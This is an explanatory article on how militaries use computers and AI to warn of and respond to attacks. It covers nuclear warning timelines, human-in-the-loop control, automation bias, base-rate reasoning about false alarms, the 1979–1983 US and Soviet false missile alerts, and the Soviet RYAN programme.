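# Military and Government Use of AI to Predict and Respond to Attacks and Disasters

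## Why governments want machines to warn and respond faster than people

Governments and armed forces use machines to detect or predict attacks and natural disasters, and to organise the response, because people working alone are often too slow. The practice began as a defence against Soviet bombers. In the mid-1950s the United States and Canada built the Distant Early Warning Line, 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces the idea of nuclear command and control back to this line. Nuclear command and control includes the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state orders the use of nuclear weapons or holds them back. Around the same time, a system called SAGE used one of the first computer networks to link early-warning sites to the centres that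 directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.

Bombers take hours to cross the Arctic. By 1957 the Soviet Union had a missile that could cross it in under thirty minutes, and the new radars, built to detect bombers, could not detect it. The US Air Force finished a second set of radars to detect missiles in 1961 and added infrared satellites in the 1970s. Since then, people have relied on machines for most of the detection but have still decided how to respond.

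AI can sort sensor data, forecast an opponent's next move and draft plans, and related systems warn of wildfires and earthquakes. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes nuclear operations as "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's AI work to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Governments want AI for all of these uses because it is fast. It is less clear whether that speed gives leaders more time to think or takes away the time they had.

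### From sensor to order

Responding to an enemy's launch takes four steps. A sensor picks up a signal, people or software interpret it and then decide what to do, and forces act. The Pentagon's plan to connect the networks of all its services groups these into three: "sense, make sense, act". Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe AI as central to the middle step, where software organises and analyses incoming data so that a commander can decide sooner.

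In a 2011 instruction, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, divided interpretation into several tasks. Hayes (2026) analyses the instruction in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the missile threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification means telling the command centres.

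*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) outlines a minute-by-minute timeline for a hypothetical Russian missile attack in which the president wants to retaliate before the missiles land.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket plume and transmit the data to warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
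| 4 to 9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9 to 10 | The head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and the warning teams confirm an attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 22 | The president chooses and authenticates the choice; the Pentagon sends the order; crews check it and transmit launch signals |
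| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

A satellite detects the missile launch after one minute. People then spend nine minutes assessing the warning, telephoning and briefing, and another ten sending the order and launching missiles from their silos. That leaves the president about seven minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, cites analysts who estimate under ten.

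A faster satellite would therefore save almost no time. The missile's flight time fixes the deadline, so software that shortened the assessment and phone calls could give the president a good deal more time. It could also combine the evidence sooner, but until radar reports arrive, from minute 10 on, the only evidence comes from infrared satellites.

Missiles from a submarine near the US coast might arrive in about fifteen minutes, which roughly halves the time available. On Blair's schedule, the president would still be deciding what to do when they hit. By 1968, Strategic Air Command's own historians were suggesting that the best military answer to submarine missiles aimed at American silos was launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land, based on sensor data. The National Security Archive has published excerpts from the document in which they suggested this.

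The pressure to respond quickly is partly a choice. A president could wait, because US submarines might well survive an attack on US territory and bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis. The thirty-minute limit comes from the risk to missiles in silos and to the command system.

### Days ahead or minutes ahead

Blair's timeline is a case of tactical warning, the detection, minutes ahead, of an attack already launched. Strategic warning is notice, days or weeks ahead, that an adversary is preparing to attack. (Official usage is untidier. Hayes points out that STRATCOM's instruction stretches strategic warning to cover anything from minutes to days or longer.)

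Better tactical warning saves minutes, while good strategic warning could give a government days, enough to telephone the other side, disperse its forces or back down. Machines are much worse at strategic warning, though. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, observes that predictive software may excel where physical laws govern the outcome, as with the impact point of a ballistic missile, and fail where it must infer intentions from actions. A leader massing troops on a border, for example, may be bluffing or may not have decided whether to attack.

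### Advice, delegation and the loop

Decision support software sorts information or proposes options and leaves the choice to a person. SIPRI divides it by function into descriptive systems, which organise and present data; predictive systems, which anticipate events; and prescriptive systems, which recommend a course of action, the military term for a possible plan setting out which forces do what, where and when. Delegation means letting software start an action without a person approving that action.

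Most public argument about this describes human control in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the specific action. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that the Pentagon adopted a similar definition in 2012. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This is still delegation, and the power to stop the system is useful only if the person has enough time to use it. For example, a supervisor who needs thirty seconds to understand a display cannot make an informed decision to stop a system that acts within five seconds.

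A person in the loop can also contribute less than the term suggests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, and experimenters have found it even where the machine only advises. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's report of an American attack to be a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worries that an officer who had learned to trust a more capable system might pass such a report on. SIPRI warns more broadly that people can stay formally in charge while opaque outputs and short deadlines leave them little room to challenge the software's recommendations.

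On the other side, Horowitz notes that tired, angry or undertrained people make fatal mistakes even without software, and that armed forces have strong reasons to train operators not to trust it too much. Both points are fair, but neither helps much when an operator has two minutes to decide and the display has been right every time before.

### Whether AI adds time or removes it

For most of the nuclear age, according to Hersman, Younis and colleagues, strategists saw almost no downside to better awareness of an adversary's forces, because earlier and more accurate warning gave more time to decide and eased the pressure to use weapons before losing them. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) applies this argument to AI, saying that if its use in early warning and surveillance can extend decision time, it could greatly reduce the risk that a war escalates by mistake.

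Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect software that combines data from many sensors to produce fewer false alarms and confirm real threats sooner. Horowitz adds a psychological argument that leaders with more time can reason deliberately instead of falling back on snap judgement.

General Anthony Cotton, while head of STRATCOM, said AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and promised to keep a human in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). His phrase could mean speeding up the staff work, which would give a president more time to decide, or speeding up the decision itself, which would leave him less.

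People who expect AI to shorten the time for decisions base this on how an opponent will act. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI-enabled warfare will compress the time for meaningful human judgement, and notes that the Pentagon calls what it wants "decision advantage". That advantage is relative to an opponent, so if one side uses the minutes it saves to act first, the other has to do the same and neither gets longer to think.

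SIPRI sees this danger even where AI is kept out of nuclear systems, because conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, launchers and command posts. Horowitz describes how a state that fears losing a conventional war too quickly to make a considered nuclear decision could adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to fire.

Horowitz finds no empirical evidence that could decide between the two claims, and the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many of the scholars who fear destabilising effects also recognise stabilising ones. The claims are partly compatible, since optimists mostly ask how faster staff work helps one government if its adversary does not react, while pessimists account for the adversary's response. The case for extra time is strongest once a missile is in flight, because better software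 does not make it arrive sooner. Before any launch, in a crisis or a conventional war, the deadline is not physically fixed, and competition can use up the time the machines save.

Horowitz also expects the outcome to change with experience, because users trust a new technology too much at first, too little once it has disappointed them, and only later about as much as it deserves. On that view, adoption is most dangerous in its early years.

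### How far to believe an alarm

Extra minutes of warning are useful only if they help someone find out whether the alarm is true. How likely an alarm is to be true depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs.

Suppose an attack has a one-in-a-million chance on any given day. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm one day in 1,000. Over a million days, or some 2,700 years, there will be on average one attack, which the sensor will almost certainly catch, and about 1,000 false alarms. By Bayes' theorem:

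P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

About 0.1% of alarms are correct. This seems wrong to most people because the sensor gives a false alarm on only one quiet day in a thousand. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012), a paper on the search for alien signals, attributes this mistaken intuition to confusing two failure rates. In this case, they are the share of quiet days that produce an alarm and the share of alarms that are false.

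The invented sensor is a fair example. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning systems for detecting computer intrusions still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with only rare exceptions getting as low as one in a thousand.

The standard remedy is to add a second sensor of a different kind. American missile warning uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, an approach the military calls dual phenomenology. In the example, two independent sensors both raise a false alarm on the same day once in a million days (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), and both catch a real attack 98% of the time. When both report an attack, they are right about 49% of the time, compared with about one time in a thousand for a single sensor.

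That improvement depends entirely on the sensors being independent. Suppose a shared fault, say in a computer that handles both signals, triggers both alarms one day in 100,000. Over a million days with one real attack, the fault adds ten false double alarms, and the chance that a double alarm is real drops to about 8%. Better sensors would barely help, because even if each were perfect on its own, the shared fault would keep that chance at about 9%.

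Warning systems often share parts. Hayes notes that the same satellites and ground stations feed both the warning network for regional commanders and the one for national leaders, so a fault could affect both. The software that Saltini and colleagues hope will combine sensor data might become another shared part. If one AI model interprets the infrared and radar data together, errors in reading the two are no longer independent.

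A crisis can also raise the base rate. If the chance of attack on a given day rises to one in a thousand, a single alarm from the same sensor is right about half the time, and a double alarm is right about 99% of the time, even allowing for a shared fault. Strategic warning therefore affects how much officers should trust tactical warning, and a mistaken strategic warning can make a false alarm look convincing.

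*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which uses Pearl Harbor as its case study, proposes doing this updating openly, with software into which analysts enter their probabilities as intelligence arrives. The paper acknowledges that such a system is only as credible as the analyst's own picture of the threat. The one-in-a-million figure in the example was made up, and real analysts have few nuclear attacks from which to estimate such a probability.

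### When to act on an alarm

A probability alone does not settle what to do. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, F the cost of acting on a false one, and L the loss averted by acting on a true one. Acting carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and holding back carries an expected cost of p × L. Acting is the better bet when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

act if p > F/(F + L)

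For a system that brakes trains automatically on an earthquake warning, F is a delay for the passengers and L is a derailment. If the derailment is 10,000 times worse than the delay, the threshold for braking is about 0.01%, so even the lone sensor's alarm, which is right one time in a thousand, justifies braking. A person asked to approve each stop would delay braking by seconds and almost never have good reason to refuse.

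For a nuclear launch, F is instead larger than L. F is the harm of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. L is smaller than it first appears, because launching does not stop the incoming warheads and mainly saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos. If F is 1,000 times L, the threshold is about 99.9%, and no alarm in the example reaches it, even when two sensors agree during a crisis.

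STRATCOM's instruction follows the same logic without the algebra. Hayes shows that for short-range missiles aimed at forces in a region, it prioritizes speed and accepts more false reports, because taking shelter unnecessarily does little harm. But the instruction requires warning of an attack on the United States itself to be unambiguous.

The formula compares only acting now with not acting, but waiting is often possible and sometimes far better. Extra time is most useful just before new evidence arrives. At minute 9 in Blair's timeline, for example, the radars may be about to provide an independent check that either makes a very doubtful alarm serious or dispels it. Governments can also take steps short of launching, such as putting crews on alert. These have a much smaller F, although an opponent who notices them may take them for preparations to attack.

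Governments will not agree on F and L either. A country with missile submarines at sea loses comparatively little by waiting, but one that fears losing its whole arsenal to a first strike faces a larger L, so its threshold for firing is lower under the same rule. Horowitz concludes similarly, without using the formula, that vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate than the United States.

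## The missile-warning false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Between November 1979 and June 1980, computers at the North American warning centre repeatedly gave false warnings of Soviet missile attacks. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system gave a false warning of an American missile attack. Officers judged all of these alarms false within minutes, and the usual conclusion is that human judgement prevented a war. The records support that conclusion better for the Soviet alarm than for the American ones, which officers could dismiss by checking working sensors that had detected nothing.

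### How officers checked a warning

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command for air defence and missile warning, ran the centre from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers processed data from satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup for the Pentagon, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites, and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles off the east and west coasts, also sent their data directly to all four posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's processed missile count with the sensors' own data.

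When a signal needed explaining, the posts conferred by telephone. Duty officers began with a missile display conference. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could take steps to protect aircraft. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of two senators who investigated the alarms, states that nobody had ever convened one (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

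The senators counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America. Together they averaged about seven a day for eighteen months without an attack, as expected when attacks are very rare. Some routine conferences followed changes to the sensors. Others arose because the satellite system compared infrared signals with those of earlier Soviet launches, which harmless events can resemble.

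The senators counted four alarms that reached a threat assessment conference. In October 1979 a West Coast radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile "with high confidence", as Odom (1979) noted that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. (William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser.) In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands for training, and the possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the call ended after five minutes, once officers had determined that the impacts were in Kamchatka. The other two alarms came from NORAD's computers.

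### November 1979: a simulated war on live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD was testing new warning software. According to the U.S. Space Force, the plan was to simulate a third world war on an off-line backup system, but the simulated launches appeared on the live displays. Reporters heard that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) repeats this account. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) calls it a distortion. Nobody could explain why the test software's output had reached the live displays, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated.

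According to a later account by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes what looked like an unmistakable all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD's computers were supplying the same false data to several command posts, so the simultaneous warnings were little evidence of a real attack, even though they seemed to rule out a local fault.

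Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Brown wrote that within sixty seconds officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed details that were impossible in a real mass attack, and that inconsistencies emerged at NORAD at about the same time. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had found none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on NORAD's display. A threat assessment conference concluded in under six minutes that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data flowed for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to declare that it was confident no attack was under way.

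By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that nobody had ordered the nuclear forces to a higher alert. But some missile crews evidently got the warning, since Forden and his co-authors describe them strapping themselves into their chairs.

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the opening of a propaganda campaign. But Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about false alerts, which were not rare.

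Brown had told Carter that a repeat was impossible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data entered the live system twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) traces one case to a radar computer that processed a simulated target as real, and the other to an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia who put a switch in the wrong position. The satellite error happened even though organisers had given everyone 72 hours' notice of the test and opened a telephone line between the posts. Officers recognised both errors at once.

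### June 1980: a chip that wrote twos

In the next failure, which was unrelated to testing, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds on 28 May 1980, too briefly for anyone to act. The fault recurred six days later and lasted half an hour. The timings below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, and from Hart and Goldwater.

| Minutes after the first false display, 3 June | What happened |
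|---|---|
| 0 (2:26 a.m.) | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles; 18 seconds later the count starts climbing, and it soon reaches 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines; NORAD tells SAC by telephone that it has no sign of a launch |
| 6 | After a brief clear spell, SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles and its duty officer opens a display conference |
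| Shortly after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already; the duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends, NORAD having confirmed that there is no attack |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The president's airborne command post taxied into position and held there, according to a fact sheet that Carter read and the National Security Archive has published. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

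NORAD continuously sent messages to the other posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the machine that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because it received its information by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the others.

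Hart and Goldwater report that the officers disbelieved the counts because the sensors had detected nothing, the counts followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were getting different numbers. Brown added that the sensor readings were on the same boards as the counts, so duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning.

Programmers then installed a check to block the error, but the check failed. On the afternoon of 6 June, SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and crews started their engines again. The senators explain that NORAD had been running the system in its 3 June configuration to reproduce the fault. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that the president's aircraft did not move this time, and SAC's alert ended after 17 minutes.

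The best-known story about these alarms may combine two of them. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recalled Brzezinski saying that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, and then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but the details fit 3 June 1980 at least as well. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., and a chip that turned zeros into twos could easily produce the number 2,200.

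### What Congress and its auditors found

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because trained people assessed the data at every step and only they could order a response. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, states that the recent false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". Both assessments could be right. Nobody prepared to fire a missile, but the Soviet Union might have noticed bomber crews starting their engines and responded with an alert of its own. A US defence official, asked by reporters about such a chain reaction, would not rule it out.

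The senators also worried that crews could miss a real attack. They asked whether the same crews could have recognised one that began during the "air of confusion" that followed the discovery that the data were wrong. Brown similarly feared that people would learn to ignore a real warning after repeated false alarms.

Both inquiries examined more than the failed chip. The senators criticised the Air Force for splitting the management of missile warning among four commands, although they found no evidence that this had contributed to the June alarms. They also objected that warning computers were bought under the same rules as payroll computers. The military had required NORAD to use standard machines that were poorly suited to the job, but GAO found no link between the purchasing rules and the failures. It attributed the false alarms to procedural errors and too few software checks on outgoing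 messages, in a system of 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions.

NORAD spent $16 million on a separate site for testing software. It also added error checks and a display of outgoing messages, and replaced the blank attack warnings with ordinary test messages. SAC deliberately slowed its response. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the crews on any indication of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data first. GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reports that false events continued despite these changes.

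### September 1983: sunlight over Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. Radars around the Soviet border could give leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30.

The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle from high over northern Europe. At that angle, a rising missile would stand out against black space, and the long path through the atmosphere would absorb most reflected sunlight. That night the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in line. Forden and colleagues infer that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight like mirrors, sending the satellite far more light than its designers had expected. This is compatible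 with a Soviet commission's reported finding that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

The computer reported one launch and, over the next few minutes, four more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They looked at the satellite's visual picture, which did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported the alarm as false. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he decided less than five minutes after the alert began, and his decision was largely a guess. Ground radar, the independent check, would have picked up real missiles only minutes later. Physics Today reports that it showed nothing unusual.

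Petrov later said he doubted the alarm because a surprise attack was unlikely, the Americans would not start a war with five missiles, and the satellite system was new and had flaws. He also told the reporter David Hoffman that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". These explanations come from interviews in 1999 and 2006, more than 15 years after the alarm, so he may have turned a hunch into reasons afterwards. His doubts about the system were reasonable, though. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judges that Soviet and Russian early warning could detect a massive attack but was unreliable for smaller launches.

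Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, disputes the popular account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm from his superiors. The alarm apparently went automatically to the General Staff, as others had before it, and Petrov's assessment followed. Even if the General Staff had believed the warning, Soviet procedure called at most for a preliminary command, which would have made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. Leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving the order. Podvig concludes that the danger is "somewhat exaggerated".

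His account of the procedure is persuasive. He also says there is no evidence that the General Staff considered action, but this is less persuasive because he describes documentary evidence on Soviet accidents as virtually nonexistent. Much of his information comes from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews, including Petrov's.

### People or sensors

A rule to reject any missile count that no working sensor supports could have replaced most of the officers' work in the American cases. If a sensor that catches 99% of attacks detects nothing, the odds of an attack fall about a hundredfold. If two such independent sensors detect nothing, the odds fall about ten-thousandfold. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* credits the lack of satellite detections with resolving three of the four alarms it covers, all except the one in 1983.

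But nobody had built that rule into the system before June 1980. The officers supplied a check that the designers had left out, even though they had never seen the fault before. They also noticed implausible warnings, such as one that 220 missiles had landed when nobody had felt an impact. The officers deserve credit, although people had also run the tests and thrown the switch that put false data on the screens. Not everyone shows the same judgement. Podvig reports that in the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on alert, and one obeyed while the rest recognised the mistake.

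The order in which sensors report an attack can also help show whether it is real. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom considered a real attack very unlikely from the start when a computer error produced a warning from a radar that should have been among the last to detect one. But a radar's failure to detect missiles is evidence against an attack only once they should have come into view. This check therefore takes time, and Petrov had to report before the radars could confirm or contradict the warning.

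The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, objects that the American alarms came at lucky moments. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been worse, officers might have gone further. Such an overlap could easily have happened, since the Kuril launches came less than three months before the chip failed. If the two had coincided, satellites would have detected real missiles while the screens showed false ones.

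### Alarms without precedent

Software trained on past data would probably have done worst in November 1979. No country has records of a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train software to recognise one using test launches and simulations, and the data on NORAD's screens were a simulation. The same thing had happened in the Soviet Union in January 1978, when a radar commander ran a training programme for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The programme showed missiles coming from China. The alarm reached the General Staff, and officers called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. A classifier trained on exercises like these would have found an almost perfect match, and better training would have raised the probability it assigned to a real attack.

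An AI system might have done better in June 1980, because software trained on normal message traffic can flag random twos in the missile counts. But an unusual message is not necessarily false, since a real first attack would also be unlike anything in the records.

The 1983 alarm came in the first autumn after the Soviet military had formally accepted the satellite system. A model trained on the system's service record would have had little chance to learn the effects of sunlight on clouds near the autumn equinox. Forden and colleagues point out that by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of data on such effects and had modified its hardware and software to filter them out. Those changes would not necessarily prevent a false alarm with a different cause.

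Petrov's argument about five missiles relied on thinking about the purpose of an attack, which satellite data doesn't contain. A present-day language model could reproduce the argument, if only because so many people have retold the story. The argument is also fallible. In January 1995 Russian radars tracked a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a single American submarine missile, on a path from which a nuclear explosion could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Concluding that nobody starts a war with one missile would have been correct that day, but the same reasoning might fail in another case. Russian leaders had better evidence, because their satellites were monitoring the American missile fields and had detected no launches.

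To prevent a repeat of the 1983 error, the Soviet military apparently also kept a satellite over the eastern Atlantic from 1984, so that it could always view the missile fields from two very different angles, at least one of them free of glare. This remedy did not require the military to predict which unusual reflections might occur.

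## RYAN, the Soviet computer program for predicting a nuclear attack

Two years before the satellite alarm that Petrov judged false, the Soviet Union began looking for signs of an American attack that would appear before any missile was launched. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, told his officers that their main task was not to miss the enemy's "preparations for a nuclear strike". The programme became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". One part was a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength, and the other was a worldwide search by intelligence officers for signs that the West was preparing for war.

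The Soviet Union wanted RYAN to provide strategic warning because its tactical warning was about to get worse. In late 1983 the United States was due to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missiles' official American range fell short of Moscow, but Soviet specialists assumed a longer one. In a February 1983 directive, the KGB estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself. If officers abroad could discover the decision, Soviet leaders would have days of warning.

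Soviet leaders might have used the days of warning to strike first rather than to deliberate. The directive referred to time for "retaliatory measures", which the National Security Archive takes to mean a pre-emptive strike. Such a strike might destroy some of the enemy's missiles on the ground, unlike a launch on warning, so it could seem worthwhile even when leaders were less certain that an attack was coming.

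### Scoring Soviet strength

Most public information about the computer model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret review that the US government released in 2015 with many passages removed. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It contained 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

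The individual weights are not public. The output was a score for Soviet power on a scale that fixed American power at 100.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold; below it, the KGB and military leaders would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security |

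The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, is said to have received monthly reports based on the model. One partly censored passage of the review refers to a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. But the board found no apparent link between the model and military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores. It could not establish how much the scores influenced Soviet leaders, though it suspected that a single number appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers.

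The score measured Soviet strength relative to the United States, not preparations for an attack. KGB analysts read a falling score as growing danger because they assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively superior. They could not test this assumption with the data, and the United States had not attacked in the late 1940s, when it was much further ahead and was the only country with nuclear weapons. Because the model included the Soviet economy, a Soviet economic downturn could make an American attack look more likely even if American behaviour had not changed.

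The fear of weakness had some basis. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required. But the simulations provide little evidence about whether anyone intended such an attack.

### What officers abroad had to look for

The February 1983 directive gave KGB stations seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out where Western leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders and bankers were doing. In the United States they also had to watch the movement of gold, high-grade jewellery and rare paintings. Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

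A later catalogue, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), covers politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Some entries would be alarming in any country, such as nuclear bombs leaving storage or missile submarines rushing out of port. Others, such as large numbers of official cars parked at the White House, officials leaving a ball early or former presidents arriving in Washington, could have many causes. The catalogue also includes troops kept at higher readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises", which would be hard to distinguish from a genuine exercise.

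The full catalogue eventually had 292 indicators, and in 1986 East German intelligence reported that it could cover 226 of them to some degree. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer disagree about the catalogue's quality in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Jones finds it more rational than the short list published earlier, and points out that the watchers had identified the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. Fischer thinks the KGB was reusing lessons from the German invasion of 1941, since officers had to look for stockpiles of oil and the mass slaughter of cattle. Both are preparations for a long war and are unnecessary for a surprise missile attack.

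Fischer also found no sign that the KGB or the East Germans had ranked these indicators, given them numerical weights or decided how many would amount to a warning. The 40,000 weighted elements belonged to the model of national strength. The advisory board writes that agents' reports reached "the data base", but does not say whether or how they changed the score. The evidence does not establish the popular account that a computer calculated the chance of war by adding up indicators such as blood drives and parked cars.

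*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, warned his East German counterparts of another weakness. About a third of American nuclear forces were always ready to fire, so a real attack might produce only some of the listed signs. Shapkin also worried that the number of indicators could deceive the people watching them.

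### How doubtful reports became evidence

The best evidence of how RYAN worked in practice comes from the KGB's London station, where Oleg Gordievsky, a senior officer, was secretly working for Britain. None of the political officers who worked mainly on RYAN there believed that an attack was near. Two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and thought the station was partly to blame because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demands. The officers kept reporting because their instructions required it.

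The reports did not include their doubts. KGB stations usually sent information without naming the specific source, and the London station added little context. In March 1984 it sent a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for over three years. That month a junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report.

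Analysts in Moscow compared the reports with their list of requirements. The list included evidence of blood drives, so officers in London had forwarded a story about a local campaign for donors. Headquarters singled out the story as especially interesting, then asked for more, including surveillance of banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

Officers could report that they saw no signs of war, and the two-week rule was supposed to make them do so. Vadim Bakatin, the last KGB chairman, later said RYAN had amounted to regular assurances that some country was not about to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. But the London station often failed to send its routine reports and received only reminders. The praise the advisory board describes went to stations and allies that supplied possible signs of war. The head of the programme called Czechoslovak reporting on the American civil emergency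 agency "priceless".

KGB headquarters in Moscow also counted defensive measures as preparations to attack. When it obtained a NATO document recommending better communications in a crisis, it told its London station that the recommendation was another significant sign of a coming strike. NATO had designed its crisis procedures to give warning of a Soviet attack, but the KGB decided that they could also be used to prepare a NATO attack.

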